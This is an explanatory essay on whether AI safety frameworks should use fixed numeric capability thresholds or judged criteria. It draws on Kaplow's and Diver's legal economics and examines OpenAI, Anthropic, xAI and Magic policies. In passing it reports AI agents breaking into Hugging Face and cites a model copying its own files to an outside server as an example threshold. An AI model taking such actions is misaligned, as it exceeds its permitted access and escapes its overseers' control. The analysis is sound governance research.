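# Rules versus standards: when AI developers should fix numeric capability thresholds and when they should commit to judged criteria

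## What rules, standards and capability thresholds are

A legislature that wants safer highways can write "no driving above 55 miles per hour", or it can write "no driving at an excessive speed". Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard. Both examples come from the article *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), in which Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, asked when each form of command is preferable.

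Companies that build the most capable AI systems face the same drafting choice. They publish policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. They can define each level with a number fixed in advance, or with a description that someone must interpret once the model exists. So far each company has made that choice for itself. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that would rest partly on a number, as A News reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

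### When the content gets settled

The difference between a rule and a standard is one of timing. With a rule, the lawmaker settles the content of the command before anyone acts, so that only the facts remain to be found afterwards. A police officer who enforces the 55-mile limit needs to know how fast the car was going and nothing else. With a standard, the lawmaker leaves some of the content open, and whoever applies the command to a particular act settles it then. A judge in an excessive-speed case has to find out how fast the car was going and also decide how fast was too fast, on that road and in that weather. (Engineers use "standard" for an agreed technical specification. In the legal sense, most such specifications are rules.)

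In his encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) uses pollution to illustrate the difference between rules and standards. A rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard might forbid the release of "hazardous" substances and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

Kaplow treats the distinction between rules and standards as one of degree. A law with a partial list of hazardous substances, or with criteria for recognising them, falls between the two. He also thinks that a law's wording matters less than what people can know beforehand. If everyone expects the courts to follow a recent government study of which chemicals are dangerous, a factory owner can read the study to learn what a vaguely worded ban covers, and the ban works almost exactly as a list would.

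Most real commands mix the two forms. In 1983 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, described the American regime for transporting hazardous materials. The regime's safety regulations were very long and detailed and prescribed the exact method of compliance, but agency lawyers set penalties case by case, up to $10,000 per violation. The statute gave them a short list of factors to consider (the seriousness of the offence, earlier offences and ability to pay), and they had hardly any further instruction. The Conference approved of the mixture because judged penalties could soften regulations that were bound to be overinclusive, meaning that they would catch some conduct that didn't need to be prohibited to serve their purpose.

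### Timing and complexity

Rules can be subtle and standards crude, because when the content gets settled is a separate question from how detailed it is. An example from administrative law shows the difference. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver considered a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulation that barred anyone over sixty from piloting a commercial flight. He supposed that the policymaker wants a pilot to retire once the expected cost of the accidents he might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. He then wrote three laws that might serve that purpose.

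- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft after turning sixty.
- Nobody who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident may fly a commercial aircraft.
- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft who falls into a category in a set of tables, which combine experience, hours in the air, age, height, weight, blood pressure, heart rate, eyesight and more.

The age limit fits on one line and the tables would fill many pages, but both are rules. The lawmaker has made all the decisions beforehand, and a clerk with the pilot's file could apply either. The ban on "unreasonable risk" is as short as the age limit, but it is a standard, and how subtle it is depends on who applies it. An examiner might weigh everything in the tables, or only the pilot's age and eyesight. Kaplow points out more generally that people who think standards are more refined are assuming adjudicators with nearly unlimited time, while real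 ones limit what they consider. A tax code, which is a mass of rules, draws far more distinctions than a jury would if asked what each person ought to pay.

Diver judged his three laws by three qualities. A law is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone it addresses, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if its results match its purpose. The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying. It may also let some pilots fly who should stop, which would make it underinclusive, meaning that it misses cases its purpose covers. The "unreasonable risk" law is simple and stays close to its purpose, but different examiners will interpret it differently. The tables may separate safe pilots from dangerous ones quite well, but they are hard to use.

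Diver doubted that a cleverer fourth version would escape these trade-offs. The age limit could exempt unusually fit sixty-year-olds, but then somebody has to define "fit". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while the ability to press 150 pounds and run five miles in forty minutes is clear but has little to do with landing an aircraft. Alternatively, the "unreasonable risk" version could list factors to consider, such as age, alertness and experience. That helps very little unless the lawmaker also specifies how much each factor weighs, which would bring back the tables.

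The FAA kept the plain age limit and refused all waivers. According to the Administrative Conference, the agency admitted that the limit would ground fit pilots, but argued that flying ability generally declines with age and that no test was good enough to measure each pilot individually. Age served as a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the danger itself.

### How a safety framework works

AI developers also rely on a proxy, using a model's capability to stand in for its risk (Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*). The danger that a model poses depends on who uses it and for what, which is hard to observe in advance. Developers set out which capabilities call for which safeguards in published policies called safety frameworks. The first appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. *Common Elements of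 Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve frameworks by December 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or some other response.

A framework takes a model through four steps, and OpenAI took a model called Astra through all of them in 2026. The first step is the threshold. OpenAI's framework defines "High" capabilities as those that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and it requires safeguards for them before release. "Critical" capabilities open an unprecedented route to severe harm and require safeguards while the model is still in development. In cybersecurity, a Critical model is roughly one that can find unknown security flaws in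 many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The next step was evaluation, the testing that shows how near a model is to the threshold. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company had preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold, and it ran more tests. The decision came on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI now believed Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The last step, the safeguard, overlapped with the others, as OpenAI had begun in August to tighten its research environments and expand the monitoring of its models' reasoning.

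The link between decision and safeguard can be quite mechanical. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the existing thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold, provided that the company had put the required safeguards in place and confirmed by a further assessment that the model did not need stronger ones. Eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey also set conditions for halting development.

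A legislature writes a speed limit, the police and the courts apply it, and drivers must obey it. Under a safety framework, one company does nearly all of this, writing the thresholds and deciding whether its own model has crossed them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's models must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation may oversee it.

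The company can also change the text. Anthropic (2026) described its policy as a voluntary framework when it released the third version in February 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its own policy in August 2026, while Astra was nearing the Critical threshold and shortly after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

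Law has begun to address these policies, but developers still choose their own thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further. Companies that sign it must define their own tiers of risk, which must be "measurable" and include at least one that their model has not yet reached.

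### Why a number is not yet a rule

A capability threshold is a rule if only questions of fact remain once there is a model to assess, and a standard if questions of judgment remain too. Rules often contain numbers, but a threshold that contains a number can still be a standard.

A numeric threshold is a number together with a fixed way of measuring it, and it works as a rule. An example is "a score above 50% on this test under this protocol", where the protocol fixes the questions, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the grading method. Applying the threshold then only requires running the test and calculating the score. Without the protocol, a model may score below 50% with one attempt per question and above 50% with ten, and somebody would have to decide which result counts.

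A threshold that contains a number can still be ambiguous. The third version of Anthropic's policy set one of its thresholds at the point where AI could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out, and Anthropic acknowledged, that this could mean either that the capabilities of AI systems improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive.

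If AI tools let each researcher do twice the work while the supply of computing power for experiments stays the same, capabilities may well improve by much less than double, and the model has then crossed the threshold on one interpretation but not the other. Anthropic published a clearer definition in version 3.1. Even with that definition, someone must still estimate how fast AI progressed between 2018 and 2024 and how fast it would be moving now without AI's help. Although it contains the word "two", a threshold of this sort is a judged criterion, whose meaning has to be decided case by case.

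A precise-looking quantity can fall between a rule and a standard, as in OpenAI's proposal of November 2026. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, suggested building shared thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better prediction.

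The formula is exact, but the result depends on which text the developer chooses and how it splits that text into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Until the companies agree on a text and a procedure, "perplexity below 8" would not work as a rule. Altman and Brockman acknowledge that interpreting their proposed criteria will take some judgment, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026).

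A practical way to tell the two kinds of threshold apart is to see whether the people applying them agree. The British government, in guidance Pistillo cites, recommended thresholds on which "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree". Forty years earlier, Diver had proposed measuring a law's transparency in much the same way, by putting hypothetical cases to a sample of the people it addresses and counting how often their answers match. OpenAI's original 2023 framework did poorly by this test where it used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" for help with chemical or biological weapons, since, as Pistillo notes, reasonable observers could differ over what that means.

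The test can also favour wording without a number. Diver observed that his vague law would be as transparent as the age limit if everyone in aviation took "unreasonable risk" to mean "over sixty". An AI threshold such as "the model copies its own files to an outside server in this test environment" might be as transparent, because anyone with the logs could see whether the model had done so.

There are three views on how developers should write their thresholds. Some critics of the existing frameworks want precise numbers, fixed in advance, that outsiders can check. Microsoft and some other developers rely on judged criteria because they consider the science of assessing these risks too young for anything less flexible. Others would combine the two in a presumptive rule, under which crossing a number triggers the safeguards unless someone shows sufficient reason to depart from the rule.

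## How the economics of law compares the costs

A developer that sets a numeric threshold does most of the work before the model exists, while one that commits to a judged criterion does most of it afterwards. Economists of law have studied this kind of choice for half a century, mostly with courts and regulatory agencies in mind, and much of their answer depends on how often the law will be applied. A lawmaker does the work of writing a rule once, but people have to interpret a standard every time it applies to them. Years of preparation can therefore make sense for a rule that will govern thousands of cases, but rarely for one that will govern two.

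### From Ehrlich and Posner to Kaplow

The economist Isaac Ehrlich and the legal scholar Richard Posner began this approach with *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), which treated the precision of a law as a choice with costs and benefits that a lawmaker can weigh. Diver built on their work in 1983. He pictured a rulemaker who keeps adding rules as long as the last one brings more benefit than it costs, and he sorted the effects of precision into four groups: how well people comply, how much harm the law does by being overinclusive or underinclusive, what it costs to write, and what it costs to apply. The cost of writing includes research into a rule's likely effects and the effort of getting everyone who must approve the rule to agree. Because agreement takes effort, Diver expected legislatures and committees to favour vague wording.

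Diver then applied the four groups to actual policies, and the number of cases mattered a good deal. When the FAA adopted its age limit for pilots in 1959, it expected only 80 airline pilots to reach sixty by 1962. By the 1980s, between 500 and 1,000 reached that age every year. Losing the right to fly is serious enough to warrant a hearing, so under a vague retirement standard a large share of those pilots might have demanded one.

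By contrast, the Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks in the United States, received about 120 formal applications a year in the 1970s. He decided them informally, in one central office, using lists of factors without stated weights. A Senate committee complained about the vagueness, and the Administrative Conference had already asked the bank regulators to define their criteria in concrete terms. Diver thought the vague criteria suited the job because the Comptroller had few cases and could decide each one cheaply. A precise rule would also have been expensive to write, since the Comptroller's staff economists had tried to model the effects of new banks with discouraging results.

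Diver distrusted general conclusions about precision, because the right amount depends on who writes a law, who enforces it and who has to obey it. Kaplow reached a more general result in his 1992 article by modeling a narrower question. He asked when someone should settle a law's details, and treated how detailed the law should be as a separate question.

### Kaplow's model

The model has three stages. First, a lawmaker writes a law. People then decide how to act, and some pay for advice about what the law requires. Finally, an adjudicator reviews some of their acts and decides whether each one broke the law.

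To isolate the effect of timing, Kaplow compares a rule and a standard that would end up with the same content. If a rule would list twelve chemicals as hazardous, courts applying a standard that bans "hazardous" releases would eventually prohibit releases of the same twelve. The two laws differ only in what people spend at each stage and how much they know when they act. Five quantities describe the difference.

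- k is the extra cost of writing a rule. Before publishing a list of hazardous chemicals, somebody has to study which ones are dangerous and at what concentration.
- c is the extra cost to each person of predicting how a standard will apply. A factory owner can look up a chemical on a list, but under a vague ban he has to find out how dangerous it is and guess whether a court will agree.
- e is the extra cost of adjudicating a case under a standard. The court has to hear evidence about the danger as well as about the release.
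- n is the number of people who act.
- p is the chance that any one act leads to adjudication.

The first three costs differ between rules and standards. Learning and enforcing the law also cost something, but those costs arise under both kinds of law and cancel out. The comparison is therefore between a specification cost that the lawmaker pays once and prediction and adjudication costs that recur.

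The result depends on whether people find out what the law requires before they act. The appendix to Kaplow's article works through three possibilities.

Suppose that nobody finds out, under either kind of law. Most drivers have never read the regulations on transporting hazardous materials, and they would not study a vaguer version either. People then behave in the same way under both laws, nobody spends anything on prediction, and the only advantage of a rule is that adjudication is cheaper. Out of n acts, np lead to a case, and each case costs e more under a standard. A rule therefore costs more overall only if

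k > npe.

Now suppose that everybody finds out, under both kinds of law. Behaviour is again the same, because the content is the same and everyone knows it. But each of the n people has paid c more to learn it under the standard, so a rule costs more only if

k > nc + npe.

The new term, nc, doesn't contain p, so a rule can be worth writing even if hardly anyone ends up in court. People save on advice whether or not a dispute follows. Kaplow stresses this in his encyclopedia entry and warns against measuring how often a law applies by counting reported cases. In his example, many small dry cleaning shops use the same chemicals, and few of them could work out the effects of dumping each one. Even if they could, each would be paying for the same research, so a lawmaker does better to specify how they should dispose of the chemicals. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, the research may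 never be needed.

The remaining possibility is that people find out what the law requires only if it is a rule, because predicting a standard would cost them too much. Let r be what it costs a person to learn the rule, and let v be the value of the better decision that the person makes as a result. People learn the rule because v is greater than r. They do not bother with the standard because the cost of learning it, r + c, is greater than v. Each person therefore gains v − r under the rule, and a rule is the worse choice only if

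k > n(v − r) + npe.

Since v − r lies strictly between zero and c, the right-hand side falls between the totals for the other two possibilities. The gain here comes from changes in behaviour, because some people who would have dumped a dangerous chemical now don't, and some who would have avoided a harmless one out of caution now use it. This gain can exist even if a court would draw finer distinctions than the rule does, because distinctions that nobody can foresee don't affect what people do.

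The calculation relies on people having the right incentive to learn the law. Kaplow shows that they do in the simplest case, where those who cause harm pay for all of it and courts make no predictable errors. Someone who expects to pay for only part of the harm may spend too little on learning the law.

### The same quantities for an AI developer

Kaplow wrote about legislatures, agencies and courts. His model carries over to AI developers if models are treated as the "acts" and the company's decision about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is treated as the "adjudication". This comparison is an interpretation of Kaplow's work and does not appear in it.

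| Symbol | In Kaplow's model | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| k | Extra cost of writing a rule | Extra cost of building a test, checking that it tracks the danger, and choosing the number |
| c | Extra cost, per person, of predicting a standard | Extra cost, per model, of forecasting how the company will judge it |
| e | Extra cost, per case, of adjudicating under a standard | Extra cost, per full assessment, of weighing evidence instead of calculating a score |
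| n | Number of people who act | Number of models that the threshold governs before the company replaces it |
| p | Chance that an act leads to adjudication | Chance that a model needs a full assessment |

A developer needs forecasts because safeguards take time to build, and it has to decide whether to start preparing before it can know what the finished model will do. The cost e includes delay as well as staff time, since the developer earns nothing from a model that is waiting for a judgment. The value of p is less than one because a model far from every threshold may go ahead without a full assessment, as Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed.

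If several companies want to share a threshold, such as the perplexity limit OpenAI proposed, k also includes the cost of getting them to agree, as it did for Diver's committees.

A company may also undercount c. Governments, customers and rival developers have reasons to forecast whether a model will cross a threshold. A vague criterion makes that harder for them, but the company doesn't pay their costs. Kaplow notes a similar problem with regulators, who may care more about their own spending on writing and applying the law than about what private parties spend. A developer that compares only its own costs will choose judged criteria somewhat more often than it would if it counted everyone's.

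### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a numeric threshold would cost a developer $6 million more to specify than a judged criterion (k = 6, with costs in millions of dollars). Under the judged criterion, forecasting how the company will decide costs an extra $0.2 million for each model (c = 0.2). Half of all models need a full assessment (p = 0.5), which costs an extra $1.5 million under the judged criterion (e = 1.5).

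The judged criterion then costs an average of 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.95 more per model. It takes 6 ÷ 0.95, or about 6.3, models for this extra cost to match the 6 that the developer would have spent on the number. The numeric threshold is therefore cheaper if the developer expects to use it for at least seven models.

This calculation assumes that the company makes forecasts with or without a numeric threshold. If it never forecasts, the saving per model is 0.75 and the break-even rises to 8 models. If it forecasts only when it has a threshold, the break-even is between 6.3 and 8 models.

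The example is more sensitive to p. If the company could clear nine models in ten after a quick look, p would be 0.1 and the saving per model would fall to 0.35. The number would then have to govern about 17 models. A developer has little reason to set a precise threshold when most of its models are far from any dangerous capability. It has more reason to do so as more of its models come close to one.

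### When the first decision settles the rest

The comparison so far has assumed that each ruling settles only one case, but court rulings usually also serve as precedents. Once a court has ruled that a chemical is hazardous, nobody has to guess about that chemical again. Kaplow describes precedent as converting a standard, at least in part, into a rule.

Precedent makes standards much cheaper. Everyone who acts before the first ruling still pays c, and the first case still costs an extra e. After that, people can rely on the ruling as they would on a rule. If m people act before the first ruling, a rule costs more only if

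k > mc + e.

The inequality no longer depends on n, the total number of people. In the worked example, half the models need a full assessment, so the first full assessment comes, on average, with the second model. The judged criterion then costs an extra 2 × $0.2 million + $1.5 million = $1.9 million, however many models follow. A numeric threshold would be cheaper only if specifying it cost less than $1.9 million extra, and it costs $6 million.

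That result generously assumes that a single assessment costing an extra $1.5 million can produce guidance as complete as a threshold costing an extra $6 million. It may do so if the first model raises all the questions that matter. More often, somebody eventually has to do the general work. Kaplow argues that the main burden of a rule, the cost of working out its content, eventually falls on whoever sets the precedent. If the first assessment has to do everything that the threshold-writers would have done, it costs an extra $6 million instead of $1.5 million, and the judged criterion costs $6.4 million in total. The developer has then spent as much on working out the content as a threshold would have required, and has had no rule in the meantime.

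The best reason to wait for a precedent is that more information may arrive before the decision. Kaplow accepts this but thinks that legal systems wait too often. Courts often announce a precedent with little more information than they had years earlier, and each case is only one data point. He suggests that lawmakers can often get information faster by commissioning a study than by waiting for a suitable dispute.

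Precedent also needs an adjudicator who is willing and allowed to be bound by it. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen 2014) describes cases in which the US Supreme Court adopted a standard and then forbade lower courts to develop their own rules for applying it. The lower courts had to return to the open-ended standard each time, so the repeated costs nc + npe return in full. A developer that judges each model afresh and does not publish its reasons is in much the same position. Its first decision reduces later costs only if it records how it reached that decision and judges similar models in the same way.

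### How long a number lasts

A lawmaker who writes a speed limit can expect it to apply to millions of drivers for decades. An AI threshold may govern a few models before the tests behind it become too easy or the company rewrites its policy. It helps to split n into two parts, the number of assessments per year and the number of years that the number lasts:

n = (assessments per year) × (years in use).

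In the worked example, a company that assesses two models a year would need to keep its threshold for a little over three years to break even, while one that assesses six would need to keep it for just over one year. Anthropic had reached the third version of its policy by February 2026, less than two and a half years after the first.

Kaplow's inequalities do not divide n in this way, but other work in law and economics has come close. Fon and Parisi (2007), in *On the optimal specificity of legal rules*, modelled how specific a law should be as a function of the volume of litigation and the speed at which laws become obsolete.

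Revising a threshold can cost less than setting the first one. Suppose the developer can keep its test environment and its staff's expertise, and a revised threshold costs only $2 million more than a revised judged criterion. Each revised threshold would then pay for itself after about two models. Kaplow makes a related point about tax codes and environmental regulations, which are very detailed and change often. The prospect of change reduces the benefit of a rule, but people still have guidance until the change comes. He adds that standards change too, and that those changes are harder to predict because they can happen without announcement.

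Timing also matters because the developer pays k at the start but collects the savings over several years, and a dollar saved later is worth less than a dollar spent now. Kaplow notes that a high discount rate therefore favours standards. If the company in the example assesses one model a year, beginning a year after it writes the threshold, and discounts future savings at 10% a year, it needs eleven models instead of seven to recover its $6 million. At 20% it never recovers the money, because even an endless series of savings is worth only $4.75 million today. Companies that expect their technology to change completely within a few years may discount at least that steeply.

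He also observes that jurisdictions may put off writing rules so that they can copy another's. A state that studies which chemicals are hazardous pays for the research, and its neighbours can then adopt the list for almost nothing. As a result, all of them may keep vague laws for longer than is good for them collectively.

AI developers have a similar incentive. Suppose three companies each expect to assess three models before a threshold becomes obsolete. None of them would find it worthwhile to spend $6 million on setting a numeric threshold alone. Together they would assess nine models and save about $8.5 million, so they would gain from sharing a threshold if reaching an agreement cost less than the remaining $2.5 million. If one company paid to develop a good test and published it, its competitors would benefit without paying.

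### When the rule and the judge make different mistakes

Kaplow assumes that the rule and the standard have the same content, so his inequalities have no term for mistakes. Diver's four groups do include mistakes. He pointed out that people misapply vague laws, and that more precise wording may simply replace those errors of misapplication with errors of misspecification.

Both kinds can enter the comparison as one more quantity. Let d be the expected loss per decision from the rule's mistakes, minus the expected loss from the judge's. The loss covers dangerous models that go without safeguards and harmless ones that a company delays for nothing. If d is positive, the number makes worse mistakes than the judge. If d is negative, the judge does. A rule is then cheaper only if

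k < n(c + pe − d).

If d = 0.5 (again an invented figure, in millions), the saving per model in the worked example falls from 0.95 to 0.45, and the break-even rises to about 13 models. If d = −0.5, as when the judge is biased, the saving rises to 1.45 and the break-even falls to about 4. If d is 0.95 or more, the threshold is not worthwhile however often the company uses it. Above 0.95, each use adds to the loss, because the company repeats the threshold's mistakes.

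The stakes in AI could make d much larger than every other term. Suppose that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of harm. If a numeric threshold led to this mistake once more in every 2,000 decisions than a judge would, d would already be 0.5. Nobody can measure error rates that small for a capability threshold. When a mistake could be catastrophic, which method lets fewer dangerous models through may matter much more than testing budgets and staff time, and the formula can't determine which method that is.

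Diver had the same difficulty with the FAA's age limit for pilots. The pilots' union, which opposed the limit, estimated that training a replacement pilot cost about $250,000. With 500 to 1,000 pilots reaching sixty each year, the limit could have cost $125 million to $250 million a year if all of them were fit to continue. But if the FAA relied on individual tests instead, it might miss some dangerous pilots, and passengers might die as a result. Diver could not tell which loss was greater, so he concluded that "even a modest saving in transaction costs" was enough to justify keeping the rule.

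This treats d as zero when nobody knows its sign. That is a defensible way to break a tie, but a developer should be slower than Diver to use it. Diver could draw on two decades of experience with the age limit and a national study of the alternatives, and he still welcomed the FAA's decision to reexamine the question.

### Assumptions that may fail for AI

The economic model treats the adjudicator as an unbiased official who would give a standard the same content that a good lawmaker would have given a rule. But a company that assesses its own AI model stands to earn money if it judges the model safe. In the formula, a negative d can represent the resulting errors, though only if someone can estimate their size.

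Kaplow also assumes that a law's content would be the same whether someone settled it before or after the act. That is a reasonable simplification for pollution, because a chemical's toxicity does not change between the drafting of a law and a trial. But developers write thresholds for models that don't exist yet, and by the time they assess one they may know much more about how it works and what people could do with it. Someone judging the model at that point can use that knowledge, whereas a fixed number can't reflect it until the company revises the number, and may meanwhile permit things that no informed person would.

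How much this favours judged criteria depends on whether people actually gain the knowledge. The age limit for pilots shows that they may not. The FAA adopted the limit because it had no better test. Two decades later, Congress ordered a study, and a panel examined a wide range of medical tests and flight simulations. It found none that predicted a pilot's loss of function accurately enough to replace age. Diver noted that testing had improved a great deal in the meantime, but researchers had also learned that pilots need many more abilities than previously thought.

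Another assumption is that n counts many independent people, each of whom has to learn the law separately. Rules save so much money in dry cleaning because thousands of shops would otherwise repeat the same research. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and each assesses its own models one after another, often with the same staff. People who judged the previous model know most of what they need to judge the next one, so c and e probably fall with practice. The worked example holds c and e constant, so it may overstate the cost of judgment.

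Rules also lose some of their value when a developer can revise its own threshold after seeing an AI model's score. Outsiders still have to predict whether it will, so the money it spent on setting the threshold gives them less certainty than the economic model implies.

Courts in Kaplow's model judge past acts, whereas a developer typically decides whether a model has crossed a threshold before releasing it, which is more like granting a licence. Kaplow says the analysis changes when a decision governs future conduct, because a definite answer then arrives before the conduct under either a rule or a standard. Diver likewise expected licensing criteria to be vaguer than prohibitions, because the criteria mainly guide officials who choose among applicants and do little to shape behaviour.

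That weakens the argument for advance guidance in AI without removing it. A company that waits for its own judgment will learn before release whether a model needs stronger safeguards, but it may learn too late to have them ready. Some dangers also arise during development, such as a model that can attack computer systems from inside the laboratory, and by the time the company makes its judgment, the development that creates those dangers has already begun.

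## The case for fixing numbers in advance

Supporters of numeric thresholds worry that developers will judge a model's safety under commercial pressure. By the time a company assesses a new model, it has paid for the training, customers may be waiting, and a competitor may have just released something similar. Doubts about safety therefore arise when the company stands to earn the most by resolving them in the model's favour. A company that chose its number a year earlier, without knowing which model would reach it, was under much less pressure when it chose.

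Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that gives novices "meaningful uplift" in making a biological weapon, and the test results for its new model are mixed. Its managers can sincerely decide that the uplift isn't meaningful. If the company had instead promised those safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a named test, and the new model scored 53%, the managers could release it without the safeguards only by breaking or rewriting a public commitment.

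SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, has made much of this argument. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that never states how much risk it will accept still sets a limit implicitly when it chooses its safeguards. Outsiders find an implicit limit hard to scrutinise. If the company states its limit, they have a reference point and can see when the company loosens it.

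Being able to check a commitment may also matter in court. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. A court could decide fairly easily whether a developer had broken a promise to act at a particular score on a published test, but it would have much more trouble if the promise were to act on "meaningful uplift".

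A numeric threshold also helps engineers plan, because they can run the same test on unfinished versions of a model. If the threshold is 50% and the score rises from 30% to 40% between two versions, the security team has a rough idea of how long it has before a model reaches it. Stelling and colleagues want companies to build a safety margin into each capability threshold, since dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and to pair it with a threshold for safeguards. A company might promise that once a model passes a certain score, attempts to trick it into giving dangerous help will succeed less than 1% of the time.

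A fixed number also stays the same when a competitor has weaker safeguards. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic could consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure risk against one another, they could all weaken their safeguards together. Companies can instead adopt the same fixed number. The shared limits that OpenAI has proposed depend on this, because companies can hold one another to a limit only if it means the same thing at each of them. They would also need to specify the number only once, and could split the work.

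### The numbers xAI published

In its comparison of frameworks, METR singled out xAI, which makes the Grok models, and Magic, which develops coding models, for their emphasis on quantitative benchmarks.

xAI started with numbers for capability. In February 2025, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) proposed thresholds on tests of dangerous knowledge and skill. One was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. The threshold was a placeholder, "X% (e.g. 15%)", next to a reference score of 22.1% for expert virologists. xAI intended to settle the values in a later version.

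xAI (2025) dropped its numeric thresholds in the framework it published in August 2025. The virology test was still on the list of benchmarks, along with three others for biology, chemistry and hacking, but none of the four had a threshold. The company set two other conditions for deploying a model.

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal set on biology and chemistry, which xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
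- The model must have a "dishonesty rate" below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

Both numbers limit how a model behaves, and neither measures what it is capable of. Under the first condition, a model that knows little biology and a model that could guide a skilled virologist face the same limit, although the second could do far more damage with the one question in twenty that it answers. In Stelling and colleagues' scheme, this is a threshold for safeguards without the threshold for capability that should go with it. (They report that no company had set a measurable threshold for safeguards, and give "refusal rate >99%" as an example of what one would look like. xAI's first condition seems to be just that, with a refusal rate of 95%.)

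Outsiders could not easily check either number. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, noted that xAI measures the first on an internal benchmark. There may be good reasons to keep a list of dangerous questions private, but then only xAI and those it trusts can run the test. xAI also did not specify how many times testers should ask each question, or whether they should try to get round the model's refusals. Either choice could change the result a great deal.

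That number looks easier to check because MASK comes from a published paper, but by April 2026 xAI was measuring honesty on "a modified version of the MASK dataset" (*Grok 4.20 Model Card*, 2026). A pass on the modified test doesn't show that the model would have passed the original.

xAI also committed to little if a model failed a test. A model that missed either number did not meet the company's criteria for deployment, but xAI did not describe any further step. For a system already in use, it said only that it "may" shut the system down temporarily. Even that depended on a judged criterion, whether xAI determined that keeping the system running would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the chance of a catastrophe.

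xAI (2025) repeated both numbers, in the same words, in the version it issued in December. They lasted about ten months. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 omits them, and it presumably replaces the December text, since it has the same title. The new framework still refers to thresholds and tiers of risk but gives no values for them, and xAI's final decision on whether a model has reached a threshold reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

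### Numbers that trigger testing

Magic instead uses a number to decide when to expand its safety policy. According to the policy text that METR quotes, if a model exceeds 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. If adequate tests aren't ready by then, Magic will halt development until they are. METR still listed the policy among the existing ones in December 2025.

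This is a stronger promise than xAI's, because Magic named a test that other people can run and a response that would be a burden to it. But the number only determines when Magic starts looking for dangers. Magic describes the dangers themselves in words, sometimes with figures included. For example, one sign of a dangerous hacking ability is that the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find new security flaws, which somebody would have to estimate.

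Anthropic used numbers for a similar purpose. In its May 2025 policy, it committed to fully assess any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed, and it defined that phrase with two triggers.

- The model had improved by the equivalent of at least four times more "effective compute" on automated tests in areas relevant to risk. Effective compute combines the computing power that goes into training with the gains from better training methods.
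- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other techniques for drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

Anthropic explained that the second trigger used calendar time as a stand-in because it had no metric that could estimate the effect of those techniques more precisely.

The policy also gave some discretion to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying it out. The officer could order a full assessment of a model that had reached neither trigger, but the policy did not mention a power to skip the assessment for a model that had reached one. Commercial pressure mostly pushes towards less testing, so the power to require more does little to weaken the restraint that the numbers provide.

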